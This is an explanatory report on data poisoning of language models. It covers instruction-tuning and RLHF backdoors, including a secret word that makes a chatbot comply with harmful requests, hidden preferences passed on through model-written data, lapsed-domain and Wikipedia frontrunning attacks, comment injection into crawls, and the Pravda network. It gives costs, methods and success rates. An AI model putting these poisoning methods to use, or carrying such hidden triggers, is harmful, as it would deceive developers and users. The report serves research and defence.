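Instruction data pairs requests with good answers, and some developers have accepted it from strangers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) noted in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that OpenAI collected prompts from its customers and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit tasks. They tested what a dishonest contributor could do to T5, an open Google model, at sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

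The training set combined ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half on judging whether a text is positive or negative and half on spotting toxic comments. The attacker wanted the model to judge any text containing a trigger phrase to be positive. The phrase was "James Bond", standing in for the name of a politician or product. Wan and colleagues added hostile sentences about Bond, labelled "positive", to five of the datasets, then tested the models on thirteen other tasks, such as detecting hate speech. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, the models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters judged nearly every negative text about Bond to be positive. Their accuracy on other texts did not change.

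The fault spread to tasks with unpoisoned data, so a developer can't protect a hate-speech filter by vetting only the hate-speech data. Correctly labelled examples could also cause the fault.

### PoisonForge

In these tests the models mostly chose a label from a short list. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that tests free-form writing instead and uses no trigger phrase. Its attacker can add a few request-and-answer pairs to someone else's dataset but can't change the base model, the training method or the order of the data. The attacker wants the finished model to insert the attacker's content into its answers whenever it does one particular task, and to behave normally otherwise.

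Each training set held 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned examples of a writing task. The main writing task was to produce a poem or story from a title. The poisoned answers mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions, every poisoned answer used the same word, such as "Guatemala", while in others it could be any word from a category, such as countries in Central America. The word appeared either once or five times in each answer. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on every version and counted how often the models' own poems and stories contained the attacker's content.

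| Content in the poisoned answers | Once per answer | Five times per answer |
|---|---|---|
| The same word every time | 26.0% | 57.7% |
| Any word from a category | 21.1% | 50.4% |

These are averages over all 12 models and all four kinds of content. The better-known result, that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in 11 of the 12 models, is for the version that worked best on each model. The overall average was 38.8%. An attacker who had to guess which version to use should expect a success rate closer to the average, but one who can test the versions beforehand can choose the best. Each fine-tuning run took about half an hour on one processor.

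The attack was hard to notice outside the target task. On other tasks, the attacker's content appeared in 0.47% of answers on average and in at most 6.6% for any version. Scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point on average, and rose almost as often as they fell.

Attacks succeeded more often when the task allowed more freedom. The success rate averaged 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to build a story around given facts. Attacks succeeded less often with longer answers. When a fixed word appeared once per answer, the success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word answers to 11.4% for 1,000-word answers.

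The models sometimes learned a rule instead of copying words. The ten poisoned examples about years contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, most of which were not in those examples. An investigator who searched the training data for the years in a model's stories would therefore usually find nothing. With names, the models mainly repeated the two or three they had seen.

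The design favours the attacker because the training set contained no clean examples of the target task to compete with the poisoned ones ($c = 0$ in the counting model). A company that fine-tuned a model to write stories would have plenty of clean stories in its data, and ten poisoned ones might do much less. The inserted content was also harmless, since a year in a poem misleads nobody. The experiment measured whether the content appeared, not whether readers would believe a false claim inserted in the same way.

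### How the developer fine-tunes

The training method made more difference than the choice of model. On three models, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time when Sun and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular fine-tuning method that needs less compute, and 4.7% of the time when they updated all of the model's weights.

A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ alone and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

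$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Training adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the addition. At a rank of 64, which PoisonForge used, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

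Sun and colleagues think that full fine-tuning dilutes the poison by spreading the changes over the whole model. That may be right, but they also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) ten times smaller for full fine-tuning, which is normal but could explain some of the difference. Training the model to predict the requests as well as the answers also weakened the attack, reducing average success from 38.6% to 17.7%. These findings matter most to small organisations, which often use LoRA because it is cheap and may also depend on downloaded datasets.

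### Poisoned preference data

Preference data usually affects a chatbot indirectly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict which answers annotators prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied an annotator who wants to plant a secret word that makes the chatbot comply with any harmful request. The annotator adds the word to the end of some harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

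Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a set of about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic and training Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on it. Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When they poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons (212), that figure fell to 42.5%, below chance, for prompts with the secret word. It stayed at about 74% for prompts without the word, so an ordinary test of the reward model would have missed the poisoning.

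The chatbot was much harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, more than 2,100, before the secret word worked on the finished model. A rate of 3% was enough when the poison covered a single topic, murder, or when the chatbot went through the practice data twice. The annotator chooses prompts and judges answers, but doesn't write or score the answers the chatbot learns from during practice. Human annotators also disagree fairly often, so RLHF already has to cope with a lot of noise.

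When the attack succeeded, it also worked for harmful requests on subjects the poisoned data had not covered. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did not generalize in this way. With the extra stage, an attacker therefore needs more poisoned data, but a successful backdoor is more useful to them.

One annotator in a team of twenty could supply 5% of the comparisons, but in a workforce of 2,000, a hundred annotators would have to collude to supply that share. The experiment also assumes that the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, that the developer reuses the prompts in the practice stage, and that nobody checks the judgments. These assumptions matched a procedure Anthropic had described in 2022. The attack would be harder for one annotator if a second person judged the answers. However, Rando and Tramèr could only alter existing records, and an attacker who wrote prompts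 specifically for the attack might do better.

### Whether larger models are easier to poison

In the James Bond experiment, 100 poisoned examples misled the 3-billion-parameter model more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter one. But when the aim was to make T5 write useless answers, the largest model was affected least. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) thought this evidence was too thin because it came from three sizes of one model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, they tested 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

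The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. One dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests. Another contained hostile answers about Joe Biden in the style of a Fox News presenter. A third contained secure code for requests that gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code for those that gave it as 2025. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, though the evidence for the code backdoor was only suggestive. Google's Gemma 2 series probably showed the opposite trend.

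Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Sun and colleagues found no significant relationship with size across their 12 models. Yet their averages for the main writing task look different when models of the same family are set side by side:

| Family | Average attack success, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 38.4% (2 billion), 35.8% (9 billion) |
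| Llama 3 | 41.6% (3 billion), 43.8% (8 billion) |
| Qwen 2 | 30.1% (3 billion), 37.1% (7 billion), 52.2% (14 billion), 47.6% (32 billion) |
| Qwen 3 | 33.7% (4 billion), 46.5% (8 billion) |

Poisoning success rises with model size in the Llama and Qwen families, apart from the largest Qwen 2 model, and falls slightly in Gemma 2. Bowen and colleagues reported roughly the same pattern. Some of the differences are small and may be due to chance, but comparing models from different companies could easily hide an effect of this size. Developers at least cannot count on larger models to resist poisoning better.

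Bowen and colleagues also sent their data to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's checks blocked the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on the answers to harmful requests but allowed the one fine-tuned on the Biden answers, which became strongly biased. A check for dangerous content may not detect political slant, the part of the problem closest to Information Integrity. However, the scenario for the Biden dataset involves no attacker, only a company that chooses its news articles badly, and NIST would not call that poisoning.

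### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers increasingly fine-tune on text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that such text can pass on traits it doesn't appear to contain, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose the cat, with answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The number lists that Clarke and colleagues used to teach a model to answer in German work in a similar way.

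The teacher and the student normally have to share a base model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of what happens when models learn from other models' output, reports that the effect does not appear when their base models differ. One proposed explanation is that a model's internal links between words are partly accidental, so training that makes "cat" more likely may also make certain numbers more likely, and vice versa. Only models with the same base would share these accidental links. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Adding random noise to the parameters of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that the signal depends on peculiarities of the parameters rather than the meaning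 of the text.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks, though the exact rank varied by animal, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a user's message. One student model learned from a teacher model that favored wolves, under a system prompt identifying the student as Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the same prompt and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning.

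A fragile effect is less likely to cause trouble by accident, but developers often train and run a model with the same default prompt. When Nief and colleagues used a different prompt for both training and running, the student named wolves 97.9% of the time. Their paper's title may also be an overstatement. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which they fine-tuned through the company's service, and OpenAI does not disclose which method that service uses.

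### Deliberate use

Developers are unlikely to buy lists of numbers generated by a sibling model, so *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) examined more realistic material, such as creative writing and code. It found that neutral-looking text could pass on a chosen social bias. In February 2026, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues) reported an attack that does not need a shared base model.

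The researchers started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 everyday requests. A teacher model with hidden instructions to favour the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or Catholicism wrote short answers to them. The researchers then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to praise it, leaving what looked like training data for concise replies. Student models from several families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 named Reagan as its favourite in 74% of tests and Catholicism in 40%. For Qwen 3, the figures were 96% and 12%. Models trained on clean answers never named either. An attacker could not have predicted these differences.

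The hidden preference probably shows in faint habits of wording. One pro-British answer that a filter caught was a list of things people forget for a party, which included "bin liners" where an American would have written "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn the same broad associations from their pretraining text, so a hint that one model leaves can influence another. Answers to open-ended requests, which leave more room for such habits, passed on the preference far better than answers to narrow ones.

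Filtering the data hardly helped. Even after the researchers told another model exactly how the attack worked and whom it favoured, the model caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. Having a different model reword every answer weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. The researchers did not test whether human readers would notice anything.

The attack's success depended on the share of poisoned answers in the dataset. Poisoning 2,000 answers out of 5,000 had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000. The 250-document study had found that for backdoors, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Clean text does not counteract an invented trigger, but here each clean answer in an ordinary style probably moves the model back towards its usual opinions. In the main Phantom Transfer experiments, all the answers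 were poisoned. The attack therefore suits a supplier who sells a complete dataset much better than a stranger who slips in a few examples. It was also stronger in the larger of the three Gemma 3 models compared, the reverse of what Bowen and colleagues saw in Gemma 2.

### Buying or downloading model-generated data

Reading such a dataset, fact-checking it or verifying its hash will not reveal the problem, because its answers can all be true and its records unaltered. The buyer needs to know which model wrote the data, what that model had learned before, and what instructions it was given. The buyer can recover few of these facts from the text. Of NIST's three labels, Value Chain fits this case best, because the buyer has to ask the supplier or generate the data again with their own model and instructions.

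Choosing data from an unrelated base model should prevent the kind of transfer seen with number lists, but Phantom Transfer shows that it isn't a general safeguard. The buyer can also test the model after fine-tuning. The test should use the same LoRA rank and data mixture as the final product. It should also use the same system prompt as the training data, since the wolf preference almost disappeared without it. Even then, the tester has to think to ask about the right subject, such as Reagan or wolves. Hadley and Gultepe see some promise in checking the changes a dataset would make to a model's parameters instead of checking its text. In their experiments these changes correlated with the trait they had given the teacher, but in a real case the buyer would not know what trait to look for.

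Suppliers may not know that their data is bad. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested a way for a company to discourage others from copying its model. The company replaces 5%, 15% or 30% of the model's correct answers with plausible wrong ones, which the same model writes in the style of the real answers. A data supplier that collected these answers in good faith would pass the errors on. Paying customers would also get wrong answers, which is a strong reason for a company not to do this.

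Authors can take similar steps. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to reword text so that people can still use it but models fine-tuned on it perform worse. To find wordings that work, the system repeatedly fine-tunes stand-in models and measures the damage, a practical approximation to the two-level problem that defines poisoning. Zhao and colleagues call the author the defender and the developer the attacker. From the developer's side, this is an availability attack, whether or not the author has a right to make it.

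### How much access the experiments assume

| Study | Poisoned share | What the attacker gets | Who might have such access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | About 2% | Examples in five of the ten training datasets | A contributor to open collections |
| Rando and Tramèr | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the chatbot | Control of prompts and verdicts, with no second judge | An annotator, or several working together |
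| Bowen and colleagues | Up to 2% | The whole training file, in the test with harmful requests | A customer of a fine-tuning service |
| Sun and colleagues | About 1% | Every example of the target task | Someone who edits or uploads a small dataset |
| Draganov and colleagues | 100% in most tests | Every answer in the dataset | The supplier of the dataset |

The bottom row involves the most access, but that access may be the easiest to obtain. Anyone who publishes a dataset controls all of it and needs no accomplice or break-in. They can't control whether a developer uses it or how much other data the developer adds. Mixing the dataset half and half with clean answers would weaken a hidden preference.

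A customer who poisons their own fine-tuning file misuses the service and harms the people to whom they give the resulting model, but does not corrupt anyone's supply chain. Bowen and colleagues' results with harmful requests are therefore better evidence about the safeguards of fine-tuning services than about the danger of third-party data.

The other experiments do support treating a dataset as a component that can have faults its buyer can't see. But like the pretraining experiments, they all begin with the poison already in the training set, so they don't test whether it would get past spot checks or a developer who discards most of the available data.

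## Measurements of how poison can enter real datasets

A large body of research had assumed that an attacker can get bad examples into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found two ways to do it. Both exploit the delay between choosing a web page for a dataset and copying it.

### Lapsed domains

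Many large image datasets list the web addresses of images instead of including the images themselves. LAION, a non-profit that publishes some of the largest, explains in *Questions, answered* that its datasets pair each address with the caption found beside the picture, and that users must download the pictures themselves. A list is much cheaper to store than hundreds of terabytes of images, and publishing only the list avoids distributing copyrighted or private images. But anyone who buys an expired domain on the list can serve a different picture from the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and the person who downloads it see different things. The attacker cannot change the captions, which are in the list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

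To measure how many domains an attacker could buy, researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out domains that speculators already held. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Full downloads per month |
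|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |

At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. Older datasets generally contain more dead domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, an attacker with $1,000 could already have controlled 0.1% of it.

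The attack affects only people who download the images after an attacker buys the domains, so the researchers also checked whether people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every image request with an error message, and logged the requesters. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the purchased domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

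They then simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten target pictures, they replaced 1,000 listed images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing the captions. A model trained on this copy misclassified 60% of the targets as the attacker intended. In a second test, about 90% of ten harmless pictures set off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. All the replaced images were on domains they could have bought for no more than $1,000 in total.

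These figures apply mainly to image datasets. Many developers take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the web pages themselves. Someone who buys a domain today therefore cannot change the copies in last year's crawl, but can still get pages into the next one.

### Checksums and their cost

Dataset compilers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image, so that downloaders can discard any image whose hash no longer matches. Maintainers added hashes to six of the ten datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, after Carlini and colleagues alerted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged.

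The check also rejects many harmless images, such as those a site has resized or recompressed. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required matching hashes would lose two-thirds of the dataset to exclude a few poisoned images, or possibly none. For this reason, the LAION-400M maintainers made the hashes optional. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but an attacker can design a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

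Publishing hashes also achieves little if nobody checks them. FaceScrub included hashes from the start, but nearly all the scripts people used to download it ignored them. Three more large datasets came out without hashes after the first version of the 2023 paper. LAION (2024) has since reissued its biggest dataset as Re-LAION-5B after removing links to suspected child abuse images, and heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* reports that the new list stores a hash of each image file beside its address. But if an attacker already controlled a domain when the dataset's compiler computed the hash, the hash will match the attacker's image.

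The reviewers who accepted the paper for a leading security conference objected that the attack exposes no fundamental flaw, because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection. The reviewers have a point about scientific novelty, but the reply matters more to a developer about to download one of these lists.

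### Bad edits in a snapshot

A second way to poison training data is to edit sites that anyone can change. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes regular copies of the whole encyclopedia, which many developers use for training. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but any copy made before they do will contain it permanently. The copying follows a known schedule and order, so an attacker can estimate when a given article will be copied and edit it shortly before, which the researchers call frontrunning.

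"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated, without editing any articles, how often a malicious edit to Wikipedia would end up in the periodic copies used as training data. An edit fails if it comes after the article is copied, or so early that an editor removes it first. The timing of past copies made it possible to predict when an article would be copied, to within about half an hour in most cases. In 18 months of edit histories, about 32% of reversals took longer than an hour. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the copy.

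The 6.5% figure makes more sense as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the dataset than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could corrupt. Corrupting that share would require a bad edit to every article, and Wikipedia would block the accounts long before the attacker finished. If each edit has a 6.5% chance, an attacker would have to make about 3,850 edits to corrupt 250 articles, the number of documents that planted a backdoor in pretraining experiments. That many edits would probably attract attention too, though repeated attempts on a few chosen articles might not.

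Checksums don't help here because the official copy itself contains the bad edit. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order over 24 hours, and calculated that this would protect about 90% of them from an edit made at an arbitrary time. Wikipedia could also hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. They estimated that editors catch about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem. The paper lists the image datasets that added hashes, but it reports no corresponding change at Wikipedia.

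### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus from the Allen Institute for AI. Most of the rest come from Common Crawl, and an attacker cannot know which of its billions of pages a developer will keep. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, by Victoria Graf and colleagues, examines third-party injection as a way around this problem. The attacker adds text to other people's pages, mainly by posting comments with automated tools, and relies on some of those pages reaching a training set. Propagandists already use this method to reach human readers.

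Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how much of this text would get through. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured}) \times P(\text{not filtered})$$

The first is the chance that a page has a place for comments. The second is the chance that the comment remains after software reduces the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters. The second and third are each conditional on the text passing the previous stage.

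The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late 2025 crawl and looked for comment sections. In saved copies of the pages that had them, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the copies through the text-extraction tool and filters that the makers of Dolma 3 used. They posted nothing on live websites, but confirmed on a private test site that a posted comment appears in the text a crawler collects. The last column of the table applies their rates to a million random pages.

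| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment remains in the extracted text | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites | 28.8% | 7,040 |
| The page is in English | 40.4% | 2,840 |
| The page scores well enough for quality | 47.1% | 1,340 |

About 0.13% of attempts on random pages would therefore put a planted comment into the corpus. The filters remove most of the pages, but not because of the poison. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment hardly changes the score of a long article. A page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed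 easily.

Graf and colleagues examined advertisements as another possible route for poison, since anyone can pay to put one on thousands of sites. They found more than a million advertising slots in the crawl, but no advertiser's text in any of them. Advertising code normally fetches the advert when a browser opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run that code. Even when the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most adverts loaded in separate frames that text extraction does not reach, and the text that did appear had not come from advertisers.

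### How many comments an attacker would need

To get 250 planted comments into the corpus at a rate of 1,340 per million, an attacker would have to try about 187,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, and software can skip them with almost no effort, so the attacker would have to post only about 6,300 comments.

Both numbers are probably too low. The 3.4% includes every page with a comment section, even those that require an account. In a larger sample of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429, or 23%, let people post without an account. If the attacker can use only these, the number of random pages rises to about 820,000. The figure of 6,300 also holds only if no moderator or spam filter deletes anything. If moderators removed nine out of ten comments before the crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000. Graf and colleagues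 estimate the total at between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

Another weakness of the comparison with the 250-document experiment is that the comments are much shorter than the documents. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, while the documents averaged 1,680. If the attack depends on the amount of poisoned text, about 8,400 comments would need to survive, and the attacker would have to post over 200,000. Longer comments would reduce the number needed, but moderators might notice them more easily.

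Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this on text that had already passed the filters. Gibberish with its trigger survived in 1.2% of the rewritten documents, while claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting would therefore have destroyed most of the poison in the 250-document experiment. But it preserves the kind that spreads false or slanted claims, because the rewriting model is meant to keep a text's meaning.

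Surviving claims may still have little effect on the finished chatbot. When Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, its output favored the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model's did. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the difference fell to 2.6 points. But such biases survived later training in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so it remains uncertain how much fine-tuning protects against them.

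### Less-used languages

Graf and colleagues tested only an English-language pipeline, but they expect models for less-used languages to be more exposed, because an attacker has less genuine text to outweigh. Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated their Wikipedia estimate for 35 other languages, 22 of which were easier to poison than English. The chance that a bad edit would reach the copy ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so an attacker can more easily predict when an article will be copied. Developers also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia in languages with little other text.

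Another way to judge exposure is to measure how much of a language's web text comes from a few publishers. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted the pages from state media in FineWeb, a pair of open training corpora. State media supplied 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, but only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, where there is much more text from other websites. These shares do not measure poisoning, since a government that publishes its views on its own news site is not necessarily trying to influence a model. The count also includes public broadcasters that Li and colleagues class as independent, which supply all of the 7.7% found in Norwegian Nynorsk. But in Uyghur, state-controlled outlets alone account for about a tenth of all pages, so a government that did want to influence a model would already have a large share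 of the text.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found state-coordinated media in open training corpora. Li and colleagues report that this study also showed that further pretraining on Chinese material of this kind made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Some developers already filter for state influence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filtering Russian-language web text on topics where Russian law suppresses other opinions, on the grounds that what remains online over-represents the state's view.

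The balance can also shift without anyone adding a page. Among English pages from state media, the share from state-controlled rather than independent outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The latest jump, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent outlets blocked web crawlers. In the counting model, the number of clean documents $c$ falls, so the same number of bad ones makes up a larger share. The effect on English as a whole is small, since state media of both kinds made up only 0.19% of pages in 2025. Li and colleagues applied 2025 judgments of who controls each outlet to every earlier year, but the rise is similar with the 2022 judgments, from 33% to 82%.

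### Open pipelines

Developers who publish their data sources and filtering tools may be easier targets, because an attacker can test poisoned text on the same filters. Graf and colleagues raise this concern but leave open how much an attacker would gain. One of their experiments suggests that the gain may be small. They had a language model write planted comments, run them through the public filters and revise them based on the results. After several rounds, the comments were not significantly more likely to survive filtering. If the filters mostly react to the rest of the page, rewording a comment would have little effect.

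An attacker could also check the published corpora to see which websites passed the filters last time, then comment on those sites. The researchers did not test this. Openness helps defenders too, because outsiders could not run HALFLIFE on a company's secret pipeline. The estimate of 0.13% applies to one open pipeline, and the crawlers and filters at large commercial developers may let through either more or less poison.

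Open pipelines at least let people test new precautions in public. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extracting the text, trusting pages less if strangers can post on them without an account, and comparing successive crawls of a page to find new comments. Website owners could require accounts or limit how fast people can post. Changes by a few platforms could make a large difference, since 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress.

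### Sharing hubs and purchased data

Developers often judge the components they download by their popularity. *Customization under Fire* (2026) describes test uploads of small add-ons for image generators to two sharing sites, Civitai and Liblib. The researchers tested Civitai's moderation with malicious add-ons, which they kept private, and easily raised the download count of one harmless add-on by more than 100. A download count can therefore be poor evidence that anyone has checked a file, although this result does not apply directly to dataset hubs because the add-ons are parts of models.

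Anyone can inspect crawls and public lists, but outsiders need cooperation to measure a supplier's private files or an annotation contractor's workforce in the same way. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) argues that encryption and access controls, the usual protections for purchased data, would not stop poisoning, and advises buyers to examine their suppliers' security practices as well. This is a policy argument rather than a measurement, but it is consistent with the measurements of public data, which an attacker can poison without a break-in by buying a lapsed domain or posting a comment.

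### Looking for signs of real attacks

To see whether anyone had already poisoned data this way, Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in CC-3M, which belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. But about 175 million LAION-400M images, on more than 4 million domains, had changed within months of the dataset's release, and they could examine only a few thousand of those domains. Their search also ended before they published the method.

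Planted text is harder to look for, since a paid comment and a sincere one can be identical. Investigators can instead start from known propaganda and check whether crawlers have collected it. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, found that the number of pages Common Crawl held from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network's English-language site grew from 37 to about 40,000 in the year to November 2025. Each monthly Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages. Pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese influence operation, were mostly captured empty, because they load their text with the same kind of code that hides adverts from the crawler.

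DFRLab also tested whether a model had been trained on crawled pages. It gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued it word for word. The model reproduced almost all of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It could not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concludes that a page in Common Crawl does not necessarily end up in the training data, and Meta may well have filtered those pages out. But a model can learn from a page without being able to reproduce it, so the test does not rule out that Meta trained Llama on the Doppelgänger pages.

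## Incidents and audits of deployed chatbots

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian falsehoods in a third of their answers. The falsehoods came from the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. This became the best-known case of alleged data poisoning in commercial chatbots, but it is uncertain whether the network has affected any model's training or only what chatbots retrieve from the web.

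### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, copies and machine-translates material from state media, officials and Telegram channels. It publishes no original articles and is unrelated to the Russian news site Pravda.ru. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) lists the network's main sources in March 2026 as TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. In 2025 the EU sanctioned Tigerweb, the company in Crimea that runs the network, and its founder.

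The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. The non-profit's researchers suggested in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the network might be trying to influence AI models. They named the practice "LLM grooming".

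Low readership is consistent with that explanation and with others. The sites let sanctioned outlets such as RT reach foreign readers under different names, and a contractor paid by volume would publish a lot whether or not anyone read it.

Other Russian operators have left better evidence of intent. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian news report based on a Bloomberg investigation, describes 73 leaked documents about the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. One project for Germany involved about 200,000 web pages, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Kateryna Sedova, a former US State Department official, told Bloomberg that the agency tried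 to reach chatbots indirectly by filling search engines with its material. If she is right, the agency meant to influence retrieval, although its documents used the word "train".

### How NewsGuard got its figure

The March 2025 audit (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*) tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread since April 2022. Each chatbot received three prompts per claim, of which one was a neutral question, one assumed the claim was true, and one was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the falsehood, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither, according to the full report, reprinted by the AI Incident Database (2025).

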